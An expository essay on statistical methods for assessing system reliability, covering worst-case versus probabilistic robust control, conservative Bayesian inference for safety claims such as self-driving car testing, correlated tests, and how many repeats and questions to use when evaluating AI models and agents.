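Engineers sometimes choose a distribution because it makes the mathematics easier. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) assumes that uncertain properties follow a normal distribution "for the ease of exposition", and says that other distributions would need further work. The uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal volumes of the region, is the more common default.

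Bai and colleagues offer two mathematical arguments for the uniform distribution. One is that it is optimal in a certain worst-case sense if the size of the bad set is measured by ordinary volume. They call this result "not surprising" because the optimal distribution is the one used to define volume. An engineer who measured the bad set differently would get a different optimal distribution. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect real plants to be spread evenly over the region.

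Their other argument for uniform sampling concerns the search for the worst plant. Suppose performance cannot change faster than a known rate as the plant's properties change, and the worst plant could be anywhere in the region of possible plants. Uniform sampling then needs no more draws than any alternative to come close to the worst performance, because it leaves no part of the region thinly covered. This is a good reason to search uniformly, but it has no bearing on how often bad plants occur in practice.

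Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, instead look for a guarantee that holds for a whole class of distributions. They assume that the uncertain properties vary independently, that errors in either direction are equally likely, and that large errors are no more likely than small ones. They also assume that the acceptable results form a convex set (one without dents or holes) that is symmetric around the nominal result. If the properties also affect the result in a suitably simple way, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of success of any in the class. Every other distribution in the class puts more weight near the nominal plant, where the controller works best.

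Their result can be very useful when these conditions hold. In one of Lagoa and Barmish's examples, a classical proof covers errors of up to 0.021 in each of twelve properties. With errors of up to 0.03, about 40% larger, uniform sampling shows that at least 99.69% of plants are stable, and the same lower bound holds for every other distribution in the class. Lagoa and Barmish compare the bad plants to icicles, thin spikes that reach towards the nominal plant but take up little room. The classical limit is set by the tip of the nearest icicle, even if nearly all the plants beyond it are good.

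The assumption about the shape of the good set often fails, as Bai and colleagues point out. Suppose a single property ranges from −1 to 1 and the system fails whenever the property is between −0.1 and 0.1. The uniform distribution puts the failure rate at 10%, but if a factory kept every unit within 0.1 of a nominal value of 0, every unit would fail.

Lagoa and Barmish found a less extreme version of this in an electrical circuit with two uncertain capacitors. The output voltage must not exceed 96.3 volts. The circuit meets this requirement with probability 0.69 when the capacitances are uniformly distributed over their full ranges, but with probability 0.49 when they are uniformly distributed over narrower ranges around their nominal values, so more precise manufacturing would make failures more common. They also proved that, for any good set, the lowest probability in the class comes from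 uniform distributions over ranges that are centred on the nominal values and may be narrower than the full ranges. Finding the widths that give this minimum is manageable for two capacitors, but it becomes a hard optimisation problem when there are many uncertain properties.

Independence is a strong assumption as well. An oven that runs too hot may change every component in a batch in the same direction, and the combined error may be more harmful than independent errors of the same size. Software poses a more basic problem, because there is usually no nominal program with small errors clustered around it, and even a one-character change can be harmless or disastrous.

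Another approach is to estimate a distribution from data and allow for error in it. *Distributionally robust shape and topology optimization* (Dapogny, Prando and Thibert, 2025) does this for the design of mechanical structures when the only evidence about the distribution is a few observed samples. For the supplier's boxes, a tester might estimate that 1% are the worst kind but allow for as many as 3%, with fewer flawless ones. The average could then be as high as 0.00309. This is easier to defend than a single number, but the tester still has to justify the 3%.

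### Worst-case design and its critics

Worst-case design seems to avoid the choice of distribution. The engineer specifies a region of possible plants and finds a controller that works for all of them, without asking how likely each one is. Many engineers consider this the safer approach and see the statistical methods as accepting a small risk in exchange for benefits such as better performance. Garatti and Campi (2013) study this exchange in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design*. A designer can guarantee a lower cost by accepting a lower probability of meeting it.

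Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that worst-case design can be the riskier of the two. Their reasoning starts with the plants that the engineer left out of the region. The total risk of any controller is

P(inside) × P(failure if inside) + P(outside) × P(failure if outside),

where "inside" means that the plant lies in the stated region. Worst-case design reduces the first term to zero but puts no limit on the second. A statistical design allows a small first term and may have a much smaller second one.

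Sometimes no bounded region can include every case. Chen and colleagues give the example of a tank that drains through an outlet. In the usual simplified model, one coefficient depends on the height of the liquid and can take any positive value, so any upper limit on it leaves out some heights. They also prove that, for a broad class of plants and controllers, the controller fails on some plant outside the region, however large the region is.

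Their main example is a plant with two uncertain properties. The growth rate, r, determines how quickly a deviation grows by itself, or shrinks if r is negative. The gain, g, measures how strongly the plant responds to the controller. Both are normally distributed, r with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and g with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The engineer assumes each property is within 17 of its mean, so r is at most 7 and g is at least 3.

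Controller A responds with a lag and keeps the plant stable if r is below both 10 and 3g, which is true everywhere in the region. Controller B responds immediately in proportion to the deviation and keeps the plant stable if r is below 2g. It fails in one corner of the region, where r is close to 7 and g is close to 3. A worst-case designer would choose A because of this corner, even though it takes up only about 0.02% of the region.

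Over the full distributions, however, A fails on 2.3% of plants and B on only 0.02%. A is 112 times as likely to be unstable. The region contains only 91% of plants, and all of A's failures are among the other 9%, where A fails on about a quarter of plants and B on about one in 440. A fails whenever the growth rate is above 10, which is just beyond the edge of the region and only two standard deviations above the mean. B can handle faster growth if the gain is high enough, and it usually is.

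Chen and colleagues also report a second set of numbers, for which the region contains 99% of plants and A is about 22,000 times as likely to be unstable. They conclude that such reversals are "not uncommon". But two sets of numbers for one simple plant, chosen to make the point, show only that a reversal is possible.

A defender of worst-case design can reply that the engineer in the main example chose a bad region. The region extends 3.4 standard deviations from the mean for the gain but only 1.7 for the growth rate, the property that causes A to fail. A region that allowed 2.4 standard deviations for each would contain 97% of plants, with r at most 14 and g at least 8. B works everywhere in this region because 14 is less than 16, while A fails wherever r is above 10, so worst-case design would have selected B.

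The size of the original region matters too. If the engineer allows the same number of units for both properties, A works everywhere up to 17.5 units from the means and B up to about 16.7. At 17 units, the size used in the example, A passes and B fails, but at 16 both pass and at 18 both fail.

This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the worst-case position. To choose the better region, the engineer needed to know the standard deviations, or at least which errors were likely. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, argue that designers seldom know how much of the probability their region covers. They recommend plotting the share of plants that pass against the size of the region, instead of relying on the largest size at which all of them pass. In one example, controller A works throughout the region up to a size of 49.6 and controller B only up to 46.4,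 but by their formulas, at a size of 60, B works on 92.5% of the region and A on 84.1%.

The engineer can plot the curve without drawing an entirely new sample for each size of region, because a plant drawn from a large region can also count as a draw from any smaller region that contains it. For a problem with 1,800 uncertain dimensions, the engineer can reuse draws to plot the curve over a tenfold range of sizes with less than 4,150 times the computation needed for a single point. An earlier method for the same problem needed more than three billion points.

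A defender of worst-case design can also question the probabilities. B's low failure rate depends on the tails of two normal distributions, which engineers rarely have enough data to check. If the standard deviation of the gain were 8 instead of 5, B would fail on 0.4% of plants, twenty times as many as before, and A would be only about six times as likely to fail as B. A worst-case guarantee for the stated region would not change, because it doesn't use the probabilities.

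The guarantee is most valuable when someone can enforce the limits of the region. If inspectors measure both properties and scrap every plant outside the region, controller A will never be unstable, while B will still be unstable in its small corner of the region. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't make these measurements and would need another reason to believe that the system lies inside the region.

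Engineers often combine the two approaches. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that begins by tuning a controller for a few plants. A search program then looks for a plant on which the controller performs badly, and the engineer adds that plant to the set and retunes the controller. This continues until the search finds no more violations. The search can miss the true worst case because it explores only the neighbourhood of its starting point, so engineers usually check the finished controller on a random sample as well.

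Kassarian and colleagues extended the search to plants whose properties constrain one another, so that it skips impossible combinations. When they applied it to a satellite, random sampling combined with the search found rare worst cases more consistently than random sampling alone. The search calculates how performance changes as each property of the plant changes, which requires a mathematical model of the plant.

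## Updating the average as test results arrive

A tester who has one of the supplier's boxes and keeps running it will gradually learn which kind it is. A box that fails once in 10 runs seldom gets through 100 of them, so a long clean record makes that kind very unlikely. Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into arithmetic. The tester multiplies the weight on each possible system by the probability that such a system would produce the record, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. After n clean runs, the weight on system θ changes from S(θ) to

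S(θ)(1 − p(θ))^n / Σ S(θ′)(1 − p(θ′))^n,

where the sum covers all the possible systems. The old weights are the prior and the new ones are the posterior. This version of the rule assumes that the runs are independent.

| Kind of box | Prior weight | Chance of 100 clean runs | Posterior weight | Contribution to the new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 90% | 100% | 91.7% | 0 |
| Fails once in 1,000 runs | 9% | 90.5% | 8.3% | 0.000083 |
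| Fails once in 10 runs | 1% | 0.003% | 0.00003% | 0.00000003 |

After 100 clean runs, the average failure probability for this box falls from 0.00109 to 0.000083. Almost all of the new figure comes from the middle kind, which fails once in 1,000 runs, because 100 runs are enough to expose the worst boxes but not these. The average falls to 0.000035 after 1,000 clean runs and 0.000005 after 3,000.

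If the box instead fails on its first run, the probability that it is the worst kind rises from 1% to 92%, and the chance that the next run fails is about 9%. If the first failure comes after 100 clean runs, the box is almost certainly the middle kind. Either way, the tester now knows that the box isn't flawless, however many later runs succeed.

The new average applies only to the box under test. If the 90%, 9% and 1% are known frequencies, the next box from the same supplier still has an average failure probability of 0.00109.

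### Choosing a prior

Testers often have no list of three kinds and think that p could be anything between 0 and 1. Many of them use a Beta distribution as the prior, with a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), because it makes the updating easy. After k failures in n runs, a Beta prior with parameters a and b becomes a Beta posterior with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Its average is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

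The prior therefore has the same effect on the average as a failures and b successes seen before the test began.

With a = b = 1, all values of p are equally likely beforehand and the average becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Using a record of 5,000 years in which the sun rose every day, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise, since the rule is meant for someone who knows only the record.

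After 100 clean runs, Laplace's rule gives a box an average failure probability of 1/102, or about 0.0098. That is 118 times the figure for someone who knows the supplier's three kinds of box. The uniform prior is very pessimistic before testing starts, with an average failure probability of one half and only one chance in 1,000 that p is below 0.001.

The uniform prior also gives almost the same numbers as the classical bounds for one fixed system. After n clean runs, the posterior probability that p is above x is (1 − x)^(n+1), which is the classical formula with one extra run. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that survives 4,602 demands without failure, and concludes that its failure rate has only a 1% probability of being above 0.001. This is correct for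 someone with a uniform prior. Anyone who reads a classical confidence level as the probability that a system is safe is in effect using that prior.

Priors with the same average can give very different averages after the same test results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider three assessors with Beta priors that all have an average of 0.0001. Their prior confidence that p is at most 0.0001 is 60%, 63% and 83%. After 10,000 clean runs, their averages are 0.000067, 0.00005 and 0.000009, so the highest is more than seven times the lowest. The third assessor's prior puts most of its weight on values of p very close to zero and a little on much higher values. The clean runs rule out the higher values, leaving a very low average. All three priors are reasonable, and 10,000 clean runs are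 not enough to show which is best.

### Using only part of a prior

Bishop and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to state even one or two points on a distribution, let alone the whole of it. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that p is at most 0.0001", based on how the developers built the system, but have no reason to prefer one distribution that fits it to another. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement. It considers every prior consistent with it and reports the result for the least favourable one.

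Bishop and colleagues developed the idea after Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was licensed in the early 1990s. Some of the reasoning about its protection software seemed to treat high confidence in a strong claim as certainty about a weaker one. For example, an expert who is 99% confident that p is below 0.00001 might use 0.001 as the true value of p in later calculations.

Before any testing, the expert's preferred value of 0.001 can be too optimistic. The other 1% of the weight could lie on systems that always fail, so the average failure probability could be just over 0.01, ten times that value. But a system that always fails would fail its first test. After only four clean runs, no prior consistent with the expert's statement gives an average above 0.001. This upper limit then falls more slowly, reaching 0.00002 after about 370 clean runs.

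Assessors often want confidence in a bound instead of an average. Suppose that, before testing, the assessor has confidence c that p is at most ε, and wants to claim that p is at most some larger value p*. After n clean runs, the posterior confidence in the claim is G/(G + B), where G is the sum of prior weight × (1 − p)^n over the systems that satisfy the claim, and B is the same sum over those that violate it. The least favourable prior makes G as small as possible and B as large as possible.

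A weight of c must lie between 0 and ε. Systems in this range are least likely to produce a clean record if they fail as often as the range allows, so the least favourable prior puts all of this weight at ε, where it contributes c(1 − ε)^n to G. The remaining 1 − c can lie anywhere above ε. Weight between ε and p* would count in favour of the claim, so the least favourable prior puts it all above p*. There it does the most harm just above p*, because those systems are the most likely to pass, and it contributes (1 − c)(1 − p*)^n to B. The posterior confidence is therefore at least

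c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p*)^n].

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a theorem that covers records with and without failures. For records without failures, the theorem gives the same formula.

Take c = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, p* = 0.001 and n = 2,000. Then (1 − ε)^n is 0.819 and (1 − p*)^n is 0.135, so the bound is

0.737 / (0.737 + 0.0135) = 98.2%.

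The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that p is 0.0001 rather than 0.001. The 2,000 clean runs multiply these odds by 0.819/0.135, or about 6, which raises them to about 54 to 1.

This assessor can't claim any bound below 0.0001, no matter how many tests the system passes without a failure. The original statement is consistent with all the good systems failing at exactly that rate, so the lowest possible confidence in a tighter bound is zero. Anyone who wants to claim a tighter bound has to justify a stronger prior belief.

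The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. For the same assessor, the same 2,000 clean runs lower the upper limit on the average failure probability from 0.1 to about 0.00012. The prior that gives the 0.00012 limit puts the doubtful 10% of the weight at a failure rate of about 0.0006. That prior rules out failure rates above 0.001, so an assessor who reused it to judge the claim that p is at most 0.001 would be 100% confident before any testing. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calls this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute".

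Salako and Muhammad also use the method to examine the uniform prior. Suppose a system must have at least a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough. They then keep only the weights that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and everything above. The requirement rises to 46,861 clean demands.

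This is because the uniform prior spreads its weight evenly over the top range, where nearly all systems are bad enough for testing to eliminate them quickly. The least favourable prior concentrates that weight at about 0.00024, where systems still fail too often but are much harder to eliminate. The uniform prior makes the strong assumption that very few systems are only slightly worse than required, although many people see it as a neutral expression of ignorance.

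Some software is simple enough that it may never fail. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study how confidence that a system is perfect should change as it runs without failure. A failure-free record is weak evidence of perfection because it can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in a trillion runs. Suppose an assessor assigns 90% probability to perfection, 9% to failure rates above zero but at most 0.001, and 1% to higher rates. The least favourable prior places the 9% on failure rates so close to zero that no practical amount of testing can rule them out. Under this prior, even if testing rules out the higher rates, confidence in perfection can't rise above 90/99, or about 91%.

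### Road testing of self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths caused by self-driving cars. They treat each mile as an independent trial with the same probability of a fatality, and assume that the car and the driving conditions do not change. For human drivers in the United States in 2013, the rate was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The developers aim to make the car 100 times safer than that, and the assessor starts with some confidence that they have succeeded.

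The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. This takes 69 million miles without a fatality if the assessor is 90% confident of it before testing, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million. A conservative method can therefore require less driving than the classical one if the assessor has good reason to trust the design, and much more if not.

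A single fatality changes the calculation a lot. After one fatality, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the goal. After 43 fatalities, supporting a limit of 8.72 per billion miles takes 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 78.9 billion with the conservative method.

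The conservative figures are so high partly because Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible fatality rate at only one in 10^15 miles. They assume some minimum because tyres and engines sometimes fail, and it has no effect until a fatality occurs. After a fatality, the least favourable prior moves the whole 90% down to this limit, because a nearly perfect car is the least likely to have killed anyone. The fatality then counts heavily against all the cars that meet the goal. If the limit were one in 10^12 miles, the requirement after one fatality would be about 2.2 billion miles instead of 3.88 billion. With no lower limit, one fatality would make the claim impossible to support, however far the cars drove afterwards. An assessor who expects failures therefore needs to justify the lowest failure rate they assume, as well as the prior probability that the system meets the goal.

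Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when the developer updates the software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80%, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. This happens because the assessor has only stated a belief about how the new version compares with the old one, and has no separate reason to think that it meets the goal.

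Beyond some point, more testing of the old version can increase the number of test miles the new version needs. In the least favourable case, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous, and each clean mile with the old version makes this case more plausible.

### When the runs may not be independent

All these calculations assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao study assessors who think this is probably true but aren't certain. They use a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973, which adds one number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The runs are independent if λ equals p, but failures and successes tend to cluster if λ is larger. If λ = 1, the system either passes every run or fails every run, so a clean record of any length has probability 1 − p.

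In one analysis, Salako and Zhao have the three assessors with Beta priors assign a 5% probability to the runs being positively correlated and 5% to their being negatively correlated. As clean runs accumulate, each assessor's lowest justifiable confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The possibility of positive correlation causes the fall, and allowing for negative correlation makes almost no difference.

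Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend this to assessors who can state only part of a prior. If φ is the weight on positive correlation, with φ no larger than 1 − c and no weight on negative correlation, the lower limit on confidence becomes

c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c − φ)(1 − p*)^n + φ(1 − p*)].

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. The table applies the formula to the assessor who is 90% confident that p is at most 0.0001 and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001.

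| Clean runs | Confidence if the runs are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

At first the doubt makes little difference. But even a good system that fails once in 10,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 independent runs, while a system with λ = 1 and p just above 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of passing them all. As the passes accumulate, this second explanation therefore becomes more likely, although it started with a weight of only 1%.

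Few real systems pass or fail every run in this way. Salako and Zhao give more familiar reasons why an unreliable system can pass a long series of tests. The test inputs may be unusually easy, the procedure that generates them may miss the ones that cause failures, or the person or program marking the results may overlook failures. In all these cases, repeating the same test gives little reassurance, and the assessor needs evidence about the test itself.

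The result is different if the system could be flawless. If the assessor's 90% applies to p = 0, confidence in the claim keeps rising and levels off at 98.9%. A flawless system always produces a clean record, so a long one is no longer surprising.

Salako and Zhao also show that a clean record can support less confidence than a record with a few failures. A system with λ = 1 can't produce both failures and successes, so a single failure among many clean runs rules it out. Weaker correlation remains possible, but a long series of successes after the failure makes it increasingly unlikely, and confidence can eventually approach 100%. The failure is useful because it shows that the test can produce and record failures, but it is still evidence against the system, and Salako and Zhao find that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

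Even this doesn't work for every assessor. If the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor's prior belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as their belief that the system meets its goal, the lowest justifiable confidence is zero and stays at zero. Salako and Zhao advise such assessors to find stronger evidence before they start testing.

In the Klotz model, the chance of failure depends only on the result of the previous run, and the strength of the dependence never changes, so the model can't represent, for example, an aircraft that meets bad weather at certain times of year. Salako and Zhao present it as a way to check how much a conclusion relies on independence, and suggest trying a more general model if the Klotz model is in doubt too.

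### How much the prior decides

One objection to these calculations is that the result depends mostly on the prior and very little on the testing. This is true in the road-testing example. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars meet the goal and needs odds of 19 to 1 to claim 95% confidence, so the 69 million miles only about double the odds. An assessor who started with 95% confidence could make the claim without any test driving.

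Kaur finds that test results with no failures can be similarly weak evidence about AI models. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no harmful answer, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 56%.

The prior matters less when the amount of testing is large compared with the target. Suppose two assessors start with 90% and 10% confidence that p is at most 0.0001. After 2,000 clean runs, the lowest confidence they can justify that p is at most 0.001 is 98% for the first and 40% for the second, which could easily lead to opposite decisions. After 6,000 clean runs, the figures are 99.9% and 96%. Many software developers can do 6,000 runs, so dependence on the prior is not a very serious objection for a target of one failure in 1,000. For a target of one in a billion, the same agreement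 would take billions of runs. Salako and Muhammad concede that, for the most demanding targets, conservative inference needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

Using classical confidence levels doesn't avoid the problem, because reading them as probabilities of safety assumes the uniform prior again. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state c and ε, so a regulator can challenge them. It also removes the risk that a curve chosen for its convenient shape will determine the answer without anyone noticing.

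The evidence for c must come from outside the method. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. For self-driving cars, they place most hope in simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Much of this evidence comes from examining the design, which a tester with only black-box access cannot do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety now wanted from self-driving cars.

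## Adding random disturbances

A gust of wind, a noisy sensor or a random choice of words can make a system pass a test on one run and fail the same test on the next. Such disturbances add one more average to the average failure probability:

average failure probability = E_θ E_x E_w[F(θ, x, w)],

where E_θ averages over the possible systems, E_x over the inputs and E_w over the disturbances. The earlier bounds still hold if the tester draws a new box, a new input and a new disturbance for every run. The tester doesn't need to measure the disturbances or know their distribution, as long as they arise in testing in the same way as in use.

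### Flaky fleets and mixed fleets

The average failure probability doesn't show whether the same boxes keep failing. An average of 1% could come from a flaky fleet, where every box fails at random in 1% of its runs, or from a mixed fleet, where 1% of the boxes fail every time and the rest never fail.

| | Flaky fleet | Mixed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run on a random box fails | 1% | 1% |
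| Chance that two runs on the same box both fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 runs on the same box | 63% | 1% |

A tester who runs each box once can't tell the flaky fleet from the mixed fleet, however many boxes there are. The difference matters to anyone who will use one box many times, and it also affects how to handle failures. Trying again usually works in the flaky fleet but never helps with a bad box in the mixed fleet, so the owner of a mixed fleet should find and scrap the bad boxes.

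A tester can distinguish the flaky fleet from the mixed fleet by rerunning a box that has just failed. It will fail again 1% of the time in the flaky fleet and every time in the mixed fleet. The tester can't use this method until a box has failed.

Statisticians describe the difference by splitting the variance of the results into two parts:

variance of F = variance of p(θ) + average of p(θ)(1 − p(θ)).

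The variance of p(θ) is the between-system part, which measures how much the boxes differ. The average of p(θ)(1 − p(θ)) is the within-system part, which measures how much results vary between runs on the same box. For a pass-or-fail test, the total variance depends only on the average failure probability, so it is 0.0099 for both fleets. All of it is within systems in the flaky fleet and between systems in the mixed fleet.

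### More systems or more repeats

Suppose a tester draws K boxes and runs each of them M times, with a new input and disturbance for every run. For a box with failure probability p, the observed failure rate varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/M. The value of p also varies from box to box. Averaging over K independent boxes divides both sources of variance by K:

variance of the estimate = between/K + within/(K × M).

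Extra boxes reduce both terms, but extra runs on the same boxes reduce only the within-system term.

For the supplier's three kinds of box, the between-system variance is 0.000099 and the within-system variance is 0.00099, ten times as large. With 3,000 runs in total, the standard error (the typical error in the estimate) is 0.0006 for 3,000 boxes run once each, 0.0011 for 100 boxes run 30 times each, and 0.01 for one box run 3,000 times. The last figure is about nine times the average the tester is trying to estimate.

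If only the number of runs is limited, no design is more precise than one run per box. Repeats become worthwhile when boxes are expensive. If obtaining a box costs c times as much as a run, the most precise design for a given budget has about

M = √(c × within/between)

runs per box. For the supplier's boxes, this gives about 32 runs per box if a box costs as much as 100 runs. In a mixed fleet the formula gives zero, so the tester should run each box once. In a flaky fleet there is no between-system variance, and the tester can do all the runs on one box.

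To use these formulas, the tester has to estimate both parts of the variance. If no run has failed, both estimates are zero and so is the standard error, which is clearly wrong. A safer method is to count boxes instead of runs. If 100 boxes have no failures, the 95% upper bound on the average failure probability is about 3%, however many runs each box completed, because up to 3% of the fleet could be boxes that always fail.

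### Random answers and changing surroundings in AI models

Testers of AI models often have one model and many questions, so questions take the place of boxes in the formula. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variance was between problems. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs.

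Treating the five runs on each of the 99 problems as 495 independent trials gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

They also calculate that repeating runs on the same problem becomes worthwhile once a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of a run, because the best number of runs per problem, by their formula, then rises above one. But a tester can only do whole runs, and by the same variance formula, two runs per problem are better than one only if a new problem takes at least about seven times the resources of a run.

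These results are for a low setting of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Repeats could be more useful at a higher temperature or in a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

Repeats can help much more when the goal is to compare two models on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The run-to-run variation remains, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that it is usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the tester ignored the pairing. Comparing the models question by question reduced this to 8 points,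 and also averaging over repeats reduced it to between 2 and 4. A tester who wants to know whether an update made a model worse may therefore need many repeats, while one who wants to estimate its failure probability on new questions usually gains more from extra questions.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, have more opportunities for random variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on the same 500 software problems, recording 60,000 attempts to fix them. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely word, didn't remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and a small early difference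 can lead the agent to a different solution.

One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, as in a flaky fleet, these figures would be 88% and 0.5%. If the agent solved some tasks every time and the others never, as in a mixed fleet, both figures would be 34.4%. The agent's results fall between these two cases, which its average score alone doesn't show.

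A few repeats may not be enough to tell whether a failure is deterministic. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third, while another scored 0.10 all three times. The paper suggests that the steady low score reflects a deterministic failure. But a model with a 50% chance of doing well on each attempt would still do badly on all three one time in eight.

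The surroundings can vary as well as the model's choices. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested how safely four AI models acted in simulated traffic on eight routes, with three random versions of the traffic and other road users and the same prompts and model settings throughout. The number of collisions varied little for two of the models and more for the other two. Three versions give only a rough idea of this variation, and fixed settings don't necessarily stop a model from making different random choices.

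A test does not measure how results vary with the things it holds fixed. In *Business Arena* (2026), models ran businesses in a simulated market, ten times each. Differences between models explained 65% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs explained the other 35%. All the runs used the same simulated world, so they do not show how much the scores would change in another one.

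For claims about a training method, each newly trained model is a separate draw from the distribution over systems. In an experiment described in *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained five image generators on each of two sets of images and tested each model with five generation seeds. For the set in which 1.21% of the images were unsafe, retraining explained 6% of the variation in how often the models produced unsafe images, and the generation seed explained 50%. For the set with no unsafe images, retraining explained 55%, so generating more images from a single model would have missed most of the variation.

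*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) similarly recommends using several training runs to measure behaviour such as whether a language model admits that it failed at a task, because this varied from one run to another. A claim about one released model doesn't require several runs, because the model's weights are already fixed.

### Statistical model checking

Whether a robot or an AI agent fails often depends on the order and timing of events during a run. Statistical model checking can test for such failures. The tester specifies a property that is either true or false of a whole run, such as "the message arrives within 15 seconds", and a required probability, such as 80%. A program then checks the property on a sample of runs, and the tester uses a statistical test to judge whether the property's probability meets the requirement.

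Testers usually write these properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens and when. In standard temporal logics, a system either satisfies a property or does not. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that agents based on language models need a logic that can also express that a property holds with at least a given probability.

Once the program has marked each run as true or false, the binomial calculation applies as before, so the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size or complexity of the system. The disturbances within a run can depend on one another, because the whole run counts as one trial. But each run has to be long enough to determine whether the property holds. A finite recording can show that a message arrived within 15 seconds, but not that a system will never crash.

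*Probabilistic verification of discrete event systems using acceptance sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) introduced a method that simulates runs until there is enough evidence to decide whether a system meets a required probability. The user sets the two acceptable error probabilities in advance, as in Wald's sequential test, and chooses a narrow range around the required probability within which either answer is acceptable. Without this range, a system very close to the requirement could take an enormous number of runs to judge.

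Runs can be slow when a language model is involved. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population, first with simple rules for everyone and then with a language model controlling one member. Twenty runs were enough for the desired precision in both cases. The twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the simple rules and 8,917 seconds with the language model. At the slower speed, 2,995 runs one after another would take more than 15 days.

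### A dispute over recorded runs

*Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) considers systems already in service, such as large computer networks, for which the tester can't generate new runs and has only a fixed set of recordings. The paper calls these systems black boxes because nobody can restart them from a chosen state. Its method still requires recordings that identify the system's state at each moment, which a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may not have.

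Sen and colleagues' program checks whether the share of runs with the property reaches the required probability. It then reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the program's answer if that answer were wrong. The program can also return "don't know". They acknowledge that their method, unlike the earlier one, can't guarantee a limit on the error in advance.

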